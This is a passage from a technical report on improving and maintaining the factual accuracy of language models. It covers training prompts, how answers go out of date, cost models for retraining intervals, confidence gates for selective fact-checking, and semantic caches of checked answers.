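| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 34.4 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
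| Own answers, claims kept at random | 53.4 | 52.1 | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Own answers, claims that passed a check | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 59.1 |

Across three models and three subjects, accurate but possibly unfamiliar text lowered accuracy in two of nine cases and raised it in the other seven, though shorter answers probably explain part of the gain. But the model's own checked answers did better in all nine. In three of the four columns above, even a random selection of the model's own claims, many of them false, worked better than Wikipedia.

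Training worked best on claims that the model appeared to represent as true. The researchers selected these claims with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim was true. This raised Mistral's score on biographies to 76.6%, even though the probe let through more false claims than the Wikipedia check did. The probe also needed far fewer labels, because it was trained on text about 250 people and could then filter answers about the other 7,207 without evidence.

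An experiment by Gu and colleagues fits the same pattern. When they gave the model a reference document to help it write the preferred answers, training lowered its score from 49.2% to 39.4%. They suspect the difference between the prompts for the preferred and rejected answers caused the drop. Unfamiliar facts from the documents could also explain it, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

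Learning a new fact may also affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which a model that had learned a new fact became more likely to give the answer from that fact in irrelevant contexts. A model that had just learned Ellen Marsh's name might name her as the keeper of a different lighthouse.

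For developers who need to add facts, the large, varied study texts described earlier are safer than a few corrected answers. Developers can also train the model on facts it already partly knows, which is the focus of *Gradual Learning* (2024). That paper cites research in which training on facts the model would probably get right improved test accuracy and preserved earlier knowledge better than training on everything.

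### Choosing the training prompts

The Meta and Binary RAR teams both started from real WildChat conversations but used them differently. At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first tried filtering WildChat, with poor results. They then asked Llama 4 to write new questions modelled on four real WildChat prompts and two factual questions from LongFact. They wanted questions that were as varied as real requests but required factual knowledge. Published samples include questions about how saltwater barriers protect groundwater and how OLED and QLED screens differ.

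Chen, Asai and colleagues kept the real prompts. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, detailed instructions for selecting those whose recorded answers contained checkable facts. They also required at least three web pages per prompt, which made the verdicts more reliable but probably removed many questions about obscure subjects, where models make the most errors.

Both sets of prompts produced broad gains. With Meta's synthetic prompts, factual precision rose by 19 to 33 percentage points on all six test sets. The share of unsupported claims fell by 42% to 51% on five of them, but by only 29% on biographies. This may be because the synthetic prompts were unlike the biography prompts. All eight published samples are about processes, technologies or everyday matters, and none is about a named person.

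Training with Binary RAR's real prompts cut the share of unsupported claims by 40% on biographies and 39% on WildHallucinations, a test that emphasizes rare people, places and other subjects. The training therefore helped with some rare subjects despite the filter. The two teams used different models, rewards and checkers, so these results can't show which set of prompts was better.

Neither set would match the traffic of a particular service. WildChat reflects the people who used one free chatbot, and model-written questions don't reflect how often users ask them. An operator with its own logs can sample training prompts from them at random, then add synthetic questions on topics where the coverage sample shows little improvement. It should keep the queries in that sample out of training. Otherwise, the model may do well on them because it was trained on them, and the operator will overestimate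 coverage for other users.

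## Answers that go out of date and how often to retrain

With the figures assumed for the illustrative deployment, retraining about every 200 days is cheapest. The best interval depends on how fast answers change, what a wrong answer costs and what retraining costs. The 200-day figure applies only if retraining brings the model up to date, which most factuality training can't do by itself.

### What goes out of date

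A model that learned a lighthouse keeper's name in training will keep giving it with the same confidence after she retires, because its weights have not changed.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models 3,511 questions about who led governments, coached teams, chaired organizations or owned companies, and compared the answers with dated records from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Common measures of a model's uncertainty were almost useless for finding facts that had changed since training, scoring 0.49 to 0.57 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Flagging only answers above the 80th percentile of uncertainty missed 55% of the outdated names, and the models gave 31% of those names more confidently than their median correct answer.

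A probe trained specifically to find changed facts scored 0.83 to 0.95. The models' training data can't include changes that happened after training, so the probe presumably detects signs that a fact was likely to change, or that the model has no information about the year in question. All the questions named a year and were about posts whose holders change often, so the probe may do worse on ordinary questions.

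A habit of abstaining stays useful longer than a stored fact, but models may not apply it to recent events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused only 32.2% of questions about events after its effective cutoff, the date when its reliable knowledge ends, compared with 5.9% of questions about earlier events.

The evidence behind the training labels also goes out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the answer keys of five popular test sets with answers they found online in July 2025. On 17% to 24% of the questions whose answers can change, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the current answer but was marked wrong under the old key. A developer who based training rewards on such a key would penalize the model for giving current answers.

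Old documents cause a similar problem. The BoolQ test set supplies a passage with each question. A small Qwen model matched current facts slightly more often than the old answer key when it didn't see the passages, but it matched the old key more often, by 12 percentage points, when it did. Web pages that a developer saves for training, as the Binary RAR team did, could mislead a verifier in the same way.

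### Can a developer keep KLCF's checklists?

Li and colleagues describe the preparation for KLCF as "permanently reusable" across training runs and model sizes. The checking used a copy of Wikipedia from 16 July 2025, which was almost 15 months old by October 2026. If 0.02% of the facts changed each day, about 9% of the checklist items would be out of date by then.

During training, KLCF labels each checklist item as consistent with the model's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Suppose a checklist names a lighthouse keeper who has since retired. KLCF would reward an older model for giving her name and reduce a newer model's reward for naming her successor, because that contradicts the checklist. The truthfulness model has the same weakness, because its training labels came from the same Wikipedia copy.

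The claim of permanence holds only for facts that don't change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a "static knowledge source" and suggest adding live retrieval. The claim about model sizes is also doubtful, because they built separate checklists for each size.

Updating the checklists doesn't require rebuilding them from scratch. If a tenth of the 693,000 claims behind the 14-billion-parameter version could change, rechecking those at 3,000 tokens each would cost about $210 at the assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

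### How fast answers change

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, most of them grouped by how fast their answers change. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the groups as "never-changing," "slow-changing" (typically over several years), and "fast-changing" (within a year or less). FreshQA leaves out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into twelve groups by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". It found that the rate depends on the situation for 1,121 of its 4,031 questions (28%). For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change hourly during the Games and not at all between them. A Llama model assigned the questions to groups, and people agreed with it on 76% of a sample.

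Neither set shows how many of a service's answers go out of date each day, because the researchers chose questions about changing facts. Jiang and colleagues' results are more useful because most of their test sets cover general knowledge. The last two columns below combine the share of questions whose answers can change with the share of those answers that had changed.

| Test set | Released | Questions whose answers can change | Of those, outdated by July 2025 | Outdated share of all questions | Average per day |
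|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% | 0.0003% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% | 0.004% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% | 0.001% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% | 0.006% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% | 0.004% |

The illustrative deployment assumes that 0.02% of answers go stale each day, more than three times the highest rate in the table.

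The measured rates could be too high or too low. Reviewers judged only 89.5% of the retrieved answers accurate, so some apparent changes are search errors. That may be why TriviaQA, the oldest set, is no more outdated than TruthfulQA among questions whose answers can change. The rates could be too low because an answer that changes every year counts only once in an eight-year comparison, and because chatbot users may ask about current matters more often than test writers do. An operator can get a better estimate by rechecking the answers to a sample of its own queries every few months.

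Counting database edits would far overstate how often answers go out of date. *WiDiff* (2026) reports that Wikidata receives 300 to 1,100 edits a minute, but these include corrections, vandalism and disputes. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, inspected 200 changes to the records of Premier League footballers. Only 9% reflected a change in the world. The rest were late additions (62%) and corrections (29%), such as changing Cristiano Ronaldo's height from 185 cm to 185.4 cm.

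Most Wikidata statements are stable. *Wikidated 1.0* (2021) examined the database's history from 2012 to 2020 and found that editors had deleted slightly under 10% of its statements exactly once, and less than 1% more than once. Some of these deletions would have been corrections.

Changes to web pages are an even worse guide. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) fetched pages repeatedly over a week and estimated that, even for "timeless" questions, half the pages would change within 22 days. That is about 3% a day, more than 150 times the illustrative rate, although the answers to those questions hardly change.

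Many facts can also change at once. *ViAdminShift* (2026) builds a test from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which made many answers wrong, and uses places the reform left unchanged for comparison. It also cites research in which models often picked the current answer in a multiple-choice test but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words. An operator should therefore test for outdated answers with open questions like those its users ask.

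### Old facts on the first day

Some of the trained model's answers are out of date before anyone uses it, because its facts come from the original model's training text. The provider's stated cutoff date is an unreliable guide to the age of those facts. *LLMLagBench* put GPT-OSS-120B's effective cutoff at September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 date it attributes to OpenAI. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021.

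*Dated Data* (2024) traces such gaps to the training text. New collections of web pages contain many old ones, and developers' attempts to remove duplicates can leave several versions of the same page. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge can instead extend up to a few months beyond the stated date.

If a model launched 300 days after its effective cutoff and 0.02% of its answers went stale each day, about 6% would be stale at launch. Retraining the same original model with Binary RAR or KLCF would not teach it the new answers. Fresh labels could at most teach it to leave out the outdated answers or decline to give them, and it's uncertain whether it would do the same for facts that nobody rechecked. A full update requires a newer original model or a separate method for adding facts.

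### Calculating the interval

The calculation below assumes that the developer has such an update and that each retraining removes all of the stale answers. Frequent retraining costs more in training runs, and infrequent retraining costs more in stale answers. The average daily cost is:

F ÷ T + q × L × d × T ÷ 2

F is the cost of retraining, T is the number of days between retrainings, q is the number of queries a day, d is the share of answers that go stale each day, and L is the loss from each stale answer. The stale share grows from zero to d × T before the next retraining, so it averages d × T / 2.

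The total is lowest when the two parts of the formula are equal, which gives:

T = √(2F ÷ (q × L × d))

The illustrative deployment uses round, assumed values of $20,000 for F, 100,000 for q, 0.0002 for d and $0.05 for L. Each day, 20 more answers go stale and the daily loss rises by $1. The best retraining interval is the square root of 40,000, or 200 days. At that interval, retraining and stale answers each cost an average of $100 a day.

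The exact interval doesn't matter much. Retraining every 100 days or every 400 days would cost $250 a day, compared with $200 at the best interval. Errors in the inputs also have a limited effect, because the best interval depends on their square roots. If answers went stale four times as fast, the best interval would halve.

Retraining may cost less than the original training because the developer already knows which settings work. At the earlier estimate of $5,500 for a single run of the Meta design, it would be best to retrain every 105 days, and the total cost would be $105 a day.

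If facts change in bursts, retraining when the share of stale answers reaches a threshold works better than retraining on a fixed schedule. In the example, the threshold is 4%, because stale answers then cost $200 a day, the same as the long-run average cost of the whole plan. The share normally reaches 4% after 200 days, but if a reform made another 2% of answers wrong on day 50, it would reach 4% on day 100.

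Checking 1,500 sampled answers at $0.05 each would cost $75. If 4% of answers had gone out of date, the check would measure that share to within about one percentage point, apart from the checker's own errors. The sample should include only questions the model answered correctly at launch, so that the operator doesn't count errors that were there from the start.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) handles uneven change more generally. For each batch of queries, the operator either keeps the old model and accepts its errors or pays to retrain. The best plan is the sequence of choices with the lowest total cost of errors and retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the same two costs.

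### What a stale answer costs

Setting L at $0.05, the price of a check, assumes that the operator can recognize each stale answer and pay to check only those. Results from Elbadry and colleagues suggest that ordinary uncertainty measures can't identify stale answers this reliably. Checking the most uncertain fifth of all answers would cost $1,000 a day for 20,000 checks and might still miss more than half of the stale ones.

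If stale answers reach users, L is the harm each one does, such as the cost of a support call, a refund or a bad decision. The table changes only L.

| Loss per stale answer | Best interval | Stale answers just before retraining | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 200 days | 4% | $200 |
| $1 | 45 days | 0.9% | $894 |
| $5 | 20 days | 0.4% | $2,000 |

If each stale answer cost about $31, the operator would have to retrain every eight days, and the cost would reach $5,000 a day, as much as checking every answer.

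### Leaving fast-changing questions to retrieval

A small share of questions can produce most of the stale answers. The mix of questions below is invented, but it produces the assumed rate of 20 newly stale answers a day.

| Type of question | Share of queries | Average time until the answer changes | Newly stale answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 85% | — | 0 |
| Slow-changing | 13% | 5 years | 7 |
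| Fast-changing | 2% | 150 days | 13 |

Sending the 2,000 fast-changing queries to retrieval would cost about $13 a day at the earlier estimate of 0.65 cents each. The best retraining interval would then grow from 200 days to about 335, and the total daily cost, including retrieval, would fall from $200 to about $132.

At the same prices, if a stale answer costs $0.05 and the operator retrains every 200 days, retrieval is cheaper for any question whose answer changes more often than about once every two years. If a stale answer costs $1 and the operator retrains every 45 days, the threshold becomes about once every nine years, so retrieval would also be cheaper for many slow-changing questions. Both figures assume that retrieval finds the right answer.

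Training can't keep up with answers that change very fast, however many people use the model. If answers change weekly and a new model takes three days to train and test, roughly 40% of them will be wrong on the day the model launches. More users would lower the cost of retraining per user, but it would still take three days.

The operator shouldn't rely on the model's confidence to decide when to search. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), a GPT model that could choose whether to search answered every simple factual question correctly without searching, but it often failed on fast-changing topics. When asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it answered that he was alive.

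Sorting questions by how fast their answers change may work better, though models are imprecise at it. Piryani and colleagues' labels sort questions into twelve groups by this measure. Without examples, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the labels for only 37% of questions and was at most one group off for 76%. That may be enough to separate questions whose answers change weekly from those whose answers change every decade.

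### When a new model arrives first

An operator may replace the original model before the 200 days are up. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes five months as a typical gap between versions of large models. The gap can be shorter. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July and Llama 3.2 in September, according to Jiang and colleagues.

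Replacing the model every 150 days in the illustrative deployment would cost $208 a day, almost the same as the 200-day plan. Replacing it every 60 days would cost $363 a day, mostly for training models that the operator discards after two months. Each new model needs its own training run and, with KLCF, new checklists.

An operator that switches to a new model instead of repeating the training on the old one also gets newer facts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* finds that knowledge cutoffs are moving closer to release dates, which increases this benefit. An operator that runs an open model can choose when to switch, but one that trains a model through a provider's service may have to switch when the provider retires it. An operator that depends on a provider should therefore use the calculated interval or the model's expected life, whichever is shorter.

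### Cheaper updates

A developer who knows which facts have changed can update them without repeating the whole training run. Thede and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They turned changes in Wikidata between February and July 2024 into 506,035 question-answer pairs, then updated the models with these in eight batches.

Knowledge editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT change the weights that appear to hold a fact. WISE, another editing method, stores its changes in separate copies of some weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Merging blends the adapter's weights with earlier ones after each batch. The retrieval system kept the new questions and answers in a searchable store and gave the model the two closest matches.

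| Method | Result as updates accumulated |
|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | Accuracy collapsed within a few hundred updates |
| WISE | Gains faded within 10,000 updates |
| LoRA | Worked for about 100,000 updates, then forgot earlier ones and damaged other knowledge |
| LoRA with merging | Slower at first, but kept improving with little forgetting |
| Retrieval | Almost perfect on the stored questions and 79% on reworded ones |

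LoRA with merging was the best method that didn't slow down answers. The questions and answers contained 6.9 million tokens, and the researchers trained on each batch ten times. By the earlier rule of thumb, training a 7-billion-parameter model this way would take about eight hours on one H100 and cost about $24. Most of the cost of an update would come from finding the changed facts and testing the updated model.

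If each update cost $1,000 including that work, the formula would give an interval of 45 days and a total cost of $45 a day. This assumes each update fixes every stale answer, but an adapter can fix only the facts on the developer's list. The list needs careful filtering, since Wikidata yields more than 100,000 changes a month and many concern obscure subjects. The test mixed changed facts with newly added ones, so it doesn't show how well LoRA replaces an old answer that the model is confident about.

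Retrieval scored higher than any change to the weights and at most doubled the answering time. Its score was near perfect partly because the store contained the test questions themselves. It also helped little with questions that combined two facts, finding both for only 10% of them. But the stored entries averaged about 14 tokens, so supplying two would add almost nothing to the token cost. For an operator with a modest list of changed facts, a store like this may be the cheapest way to postpone retraining.

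Sparse memory finetuning, a newer alternative, adds a large table of memory entries to the model and, at each training step, updates only the few that matter most for the new material. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that this taught a model more of the new facts than LoRA or full finetuning, which updates all the weights, and did much less damage to its other knowledge. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports little forgetting with this method, while full finetuning learned little and severely damaged the model's performance on mathematics problems.

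An independent test was less favourable. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of forgetting stayed within about one point of where they started. LoRA and full finetuning raised the exam score more but clearly worsened both measures. The model was very small, and a developer would have to add the memory layers before any updates, so LoRA with merging has stronger evidence for large numbers of facts.

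Any of these changes to the weights could also weaken the habits the model learned from the fact checks, since training on unfamiliar facts can make a model guess more. The operator should repeat its factual tests after each update. This would add little to the cost, at the earlier estimate of $88 for Meta's six test sets.

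## Checking only the answers that need it

An operator can combine training with live checking. The trained model answers every question, a cheap test called a gate estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, and only doubtful answers go on to retrieval or a full check. The escalation share (s) is the share of questions that need this extra step. Questions about fast-changing facts should go to retrieval regardless of the gate's estimate, because models often give outdated answers with confidence.

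### What a gate saves and what it misses

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. The gate flags 300 answers for checking, including 80 of the wrong ones, and the check corrects 90% of the wrong answers it receives. The check therefore corrects 72 answers and misses 8. The gate never flagged the other 20, so 28 errors remain. Checking all 1,000 answers would leave 10 errors. At the assumed $0.05 per check, using the gate reduces the cost from $50 to $15.

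The first 300 checks cost about $0.21 per repaired answer. Checking the other 700 would cost $35 and repair only 18 more answers, at $1.94 each. The table shows how the trade-off changes as the operator lowers the threshold to flag more answers. The numbers of wrong answers caught are invented, apart from the 300-answer case above.

| Answers flagged | Wrong answers caught | Errors left | Cost of checks | Cost per additional repair |
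|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 59.5 | $5 | $0.12 |
| 300 | 80 | 28 | $15 | $0.32 |
| 500 | 92 | 17.2 | $25 | $0.93 |
| 700 | 97 | 12.7 | $35 | $2.22 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | $50 | $5.56 |

The last few errors are expensive to catch because the model is confident about them. The gate can't separate them from correct answers, so the operator has to check hundreds of correct answers to find them. Any that the operator doesn't catch reach users without any sign of doubt.

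A check is worth buying when:

chance the answer is wrong × share of errors the check repairs × loss per error > cost of the check

If an error costs $1, the operator should check any answer with more than a 5.6% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $10, the threshold falls to 0.56%.

Liang and Kawaguchi (2026) tested a similar rule on mathematics and reasoning problems in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*. At each step, their system accepts the current answer, returns a safer one or uses more computing, depending on the estimated chance of success minus a penalty for the computing used. Compared with the best fixed policy, it used about 30% less computing on one task and 16% less on another, with slightly better overall results. The rule needs accurate probabilities, so they first adjusted the confidence estimates to match how often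 answers were right. Fact-checking may not save as much computing.

A gate can also protect right answers from a faulty check. Suppose the check wrongly changes 5% of the right answers it receives. Checking everything would spoil 45 of the 900 right answers and leave 55 errors in total. The gate would send only 220 right answers to the check and leave 39 errors in total. In this example, the gate leaves fewer errors if the check spoils more than about 2.6% of the right answers it receives.

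### Asking the model

The cheapest way to decide which answers to check is to use the model's abstentions, since detecting "I don't know" adds no cost. In the PopQA experiment, the model trained with Binary RAR got about 79% of questions wrong when it had to guess and 27% when it could abstain, so abstention caught about two thirds of the potential errors. The model abstained on 55% of the questions, and it would have got about 95% of those wrong. PopQA asks about many obscure subjects, so a typical service should escalate a smaller share of its questions.

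Abstention works less well for long answers, where a model may know some of the facts. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to abstain, its average score for precision and completeness on long answers fell from 65.6 to 30.2. In their own method, calibration-aware generation, the model labels some reasoning steps as unreliable. An operator could first test how many errors the labels catch, and then search for evidence only on the steps labeled unreliable.

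Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *The cost of truth* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a checker called FIRE that does this for each claim. If the model's confidence is above a threshold, FIRE gives a verdict without searching. Otherwise, it searches the web and saves the results to use on other claims in the same text. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE performed about as well as other checkers, while model costs fell 7.6-fold and search costs 16.5-fold. Those reductions would bring a check that costs 5 cents, 3 for the model and 2 for searches, down to about half a cent.

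However, the confidence that models report is often too high. On one set of claims, FIRE scored 0.23 out of 1 at identifying false claims when it used GPT-3.5, and 0.65 when it used the more capable GPT-4.1. An operator that uses a small model to save money may therefore choose poorly which answers to check.

### Probabilities and opposing explanations

In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) replaced self-reported confidence with two measurements. Their method, PCC, works on one claim at a time.

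Certainty is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" as its next word when asked whether the claim is true. If it assigns 85% to "true" and 10% to "false", its certainty is 0.75.

To measure consistency, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false. A second, smaller model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and PCC subtracts the average estimate from 1. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer will name Canberra under both assumptions, so its explanations will agree.

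| Certainty | Consistency | What PCC does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Accepts the model's verdict without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations disagree most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for it |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly until the evidence seems sufficient |

With GPT-4o, PCC scored 0.62, 0.68 and 0.76 at identifying false claims in three tests, while FIRE scored 0.58, 0.63 and 0.66. With GPT-3.5, PCC scored 0.66 on one test and FIRE scored 0.23. Two of the three tests used fewer than 200 claims each, so small differences could be due to chance.

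PCC was better calibrated than self-reported confidence in all 15 combinations of model and test. But combining its two measures gave the best calibration in only five of them, while consistency alone was best in nine and certainty alone in one. This contradicts the paper's claim that the combination is best in nearly all settings. The combination may do worse than claimed partly because PCC sets certainty to 1 whenever the two most likely words are forms of the same verdict. For example, a model that gives 36% to "True", 34% to "true" and 30% to "False" gets a certainty of 1.

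Measuring consistency costs more than measuring certainty because the model has to write explanations. At the assumed price of $4 per million tokens, six explanations of 60 tokens each would cost about 0.14 cents per claim, compared with the earlier estimate of 1.1 cents for a full check. The paper reports accuracy but not the number of searches, so an operator would have to use its own traffic to measure the share of claims that are escalated.

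For claims with high certainty and low consistency, a search aimed at the contradiction did better than the repeated search in all three tests, by 2 to 12 percentage points. For claims with low certainty and high consistency, the paper's table and text conflict on which search did better.

### Agreement between samples

Semantic entropy measures whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* used it to detect false answers. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates:

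entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of answers in one group. Suppose a model gives the height of the Carrow Point lighthouse ten times. If six answers are 34 metres, three are 24 and one is 30, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten are 34 metres, the entropy is zero and the gate accepts the answer, even though it is wrong. Semantic entropy can detect guessing but not an error that the model repeats every time.

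Ten answers of 50 tokens each would cost 0.2 cents at $4 per million tokens. Ten answers of 500 tokens each would cost 2 cents, which is 40% of the assumed price of a full check. The operator would pay those 2 cents for every query. Long answers are also hard to group by meaning, because two of them can agree on most facts and differ on one.

In 2024, some of the same researchers developed a cheaper version called semantic entropy probes. The developer samples repeated answers and trains a probe to predict their entropy from the model's internal activity. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, so repeated sampling becomes part of the upfront cost.

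### Checking claims from internal knowledge

Newer probes predict directly whether a claim is true. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods on nine sets of claims, using three small open models. The paper's own probe, INTRA, records activity in the middle third of the model's layers while the model reads a claim. A simple classifier at each layer estimates the chance that the claim is true, and INTRA combines the estimates into one score. The researchers trained INTRA only on claims from PopQA, so the other eight sets tested whether it works on unfamiliar material.

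They scored each method by how often it rates a false claim as more doubtful than a true one. Guessing scores 50, and perfect ranking scores 100. The last two columns below show what these scores would mean in the 1,000-answer example if 300 answers are again flagged and 90% of the errors caught are repaired. These estimates are based on the assumption that doubt scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

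| Gate | Ranking score | Wrong answers caught, of 100 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 30 | 73 |
| Probability of the claim's words | 68.8 | 54 | 52 |
| The model's own rating | 72.0 | 58 | 48 |
| INTRA | 73.3 | 60 | 46 |
| The model's own rating, with five search results | 77.5 | 66 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 84.0 | 77 | 31 |

None of these gates matches the one in the example, which catches 80 wrong answers and would need a ranking score of about 86. With INTRA, 46 errors would remain instead of 28. An operator that assumes the example's catch rate is typical will underestimate how many errors reach users.

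INTRA used about a twentieth of the computing time of the version with search results. On Llama 3.1, both had a ranking score of 77.7, but on Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, three older probes scored higher than INTRA. INTRA also needs access to the model's internal activity, which providers of closed models don't usually offer. An operator without that access can use a large model as the gate. At the highest token prices assumed earlier, each check would cost 0.25 cents for a 300-token prompt and a 50-token verdict.

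Word probabilities are least useful on obscure subjects, where models make the most errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that these probabilities failed on the least popular subjects in PopQA. The models' own ratings worked better on those subjects, but the models refused to rate up to 58% of claims in languages other than English.

For long answers, an operator can avoid more checks by applying the gate to each claim instead of the whole answer. If the gate has a 30% chance of flagging each claim, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one flagged claim. Checking the whole answer whenever a claim is flagged would therefore save almost nothing, while checking only the flagged claims would save about 70% of the claim checks.

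### Whether training helps the gate

Training can make a model express its doubts more often, but it can also leave errors that are harder to detect. None of the experiments above ran the same gate on a model before and after factuality training, so the evidence is indirect.

Binary RAR gives the clearest evidence that training can help. Before training, the model abstained on 8% of PopQA questions and caught about 11% of its potential errors. After training, it caught two thirds. But almost every abstention was justified both before and after training, so the model may have become more willing to act on its doubts without getting better at recognizing errors. Even after training, most of the answers it gave were wrong, so its decision to answer was a poor sign that it was right.

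Training can also produce a gate as a by-product. For example, an operator that has used KLCF could keep its truthfulness model and run it on live answers. However, KLCF rewards the language model for making claims that the truthfulness model accepts, so the false claims that remain may be the ones the truthfulness model can't detect. A gate trained on separate data would be safer.

Even with an independent gate, training may remove the easy errors first. In the 1,000-answer example, the gate catches 80 errors and misses 20. Suppose training prevents 60 of the errors the gate would catch and none of those it would miss. The gate would then catch only half of the 40 remaining errors, and 22 would be left after checking, compared with 28 without training. Training would reduce the model's errors by 60% but the errors that reach users by only 21%.

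The opposite could happen if training mostly removes confident errors. An operator therefore needs to measure the gate again on the trained model, using a random sample of unflagged answers as well as flagged ones. Probes like INTRA also need retraining, or at least retesting, because they depend on internal activity that changes with the weights.

### Making the remaining checks cheaper

An operator can start with a cheap check and use an expensive one only if the cheap one fails. *CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) applies this to claims that can be checked against a database, such as the number of accidents an airline has had. The system first asks a language model to write a database query in one attempt. If that fails, it may try again or use an agent that works in several steps. It measures the cost and success rate of each method on sample claims, then chooses the cheapest order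 of methods that meets an accuracy target.

If a $0.005 check settles 70% of flagged answers and the rest also need a $0.05 check, the average cost is $0.02 per flagged answer. This works only if the operator can tell when the cheap check has failed. CEDAR compares the query's result with the number in the claim and tries another method if the two are far apart. There is no such simple test for claims checked against web pages. CEDAR also marks a claim as correct if no method produces a working query, which would be a risky default for a chatbot.

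Some checkers generate several lines of reasoning about a claim and keep the one that a verifier rates as best supported. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested stopping this process once the verdict looks stable. Stopping early cut waiting time by 42.0% and estimated cost by 43.7%, with similar accuracy. Another method, which predicts which lines of reasoning are worth verifying, cut verifier calls by 44.5% and 53.7% compared with verifying all of them.

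Those savings apply only to an operator that already pays for many attempts. If eight attempts cost 8 cents, early stopping would reduce the cost to about 4.5 cents, but a single attempt would cost 1 cent. The operator should first test whether the extra attempts improve its verdicts enough to justify their price.

### Storing checked answers

Storing a checked answer spreads the cost of the check over every use of that answer, without changing the model's weights. Checking the answers to 10,000 common questions at $0.05 each would cost $500, while teaching the model the same facts would cost about $62,000 by the earlier estimate. Storage can also justify a better check, because any error the check misses reaches users each time the answer is reused. If users receive a stored answer 1,000 times, a $0.50 check costs only 0.05 cents per use.

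A semantic cache recognizes questions that have the same meaning but different wording. It turns each question into an embedding and returns a stored answer if the new question is similar enough to an old one. The saving depends on the hit rate, the share of questions that the cache answers.

Similarity doesn't reliably show whether two questions have the same answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that adding a condition to a question can change the answer while barely changing the embedding. For example, "How tall is Carrow Point lighthouse?" and "How tall was Carrow Point lighthouse in 1880?" are very similar but may have different answers. If a wrong match is at least as similar as a right one, any threshold that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one. Even when the match is correct, the stored answer may be wrong, such as the Matterhorn for the tallest mountain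 in the Alps.

Raising the similarity threshold reduces bad matches but also reduces hits. In *TweakLLM* (2025), which tested pairs of Quora questions, the stored answer failed to answer the new question in about 10% of hits at a threshold of 0.70. At 0.97, one version cut this to 3% but found only about a fifth of the usable matches. TweakLLM instead has a small model adapt the stored answer to the new question. The original check doesn't guarantee that the adapted answer is correct.

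Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, set a limit on the share of all queries that may receive a wrong match. Their cache, Surplus, takes 20% of the queries it could answer and sends them to the language model instead. It then compares the results and becomes stricter if it finds too many errors. The table compares Surplus with an earlier cache, vCache, at a limit of 1%. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

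| Queries | Cache | Hit rate | Wrong matches, share of all queries | Wrong matches, share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | vCache | 3.5% | 0.41% | 12% |
| Web searches | Surplus | 6.9% | 0.66% | 10% |
| Chatbot prompts with added paraphrases | vCache | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Chatbot prompts with added paraphrases | Surplus | 25.5% | 0.52% | 2.0% |

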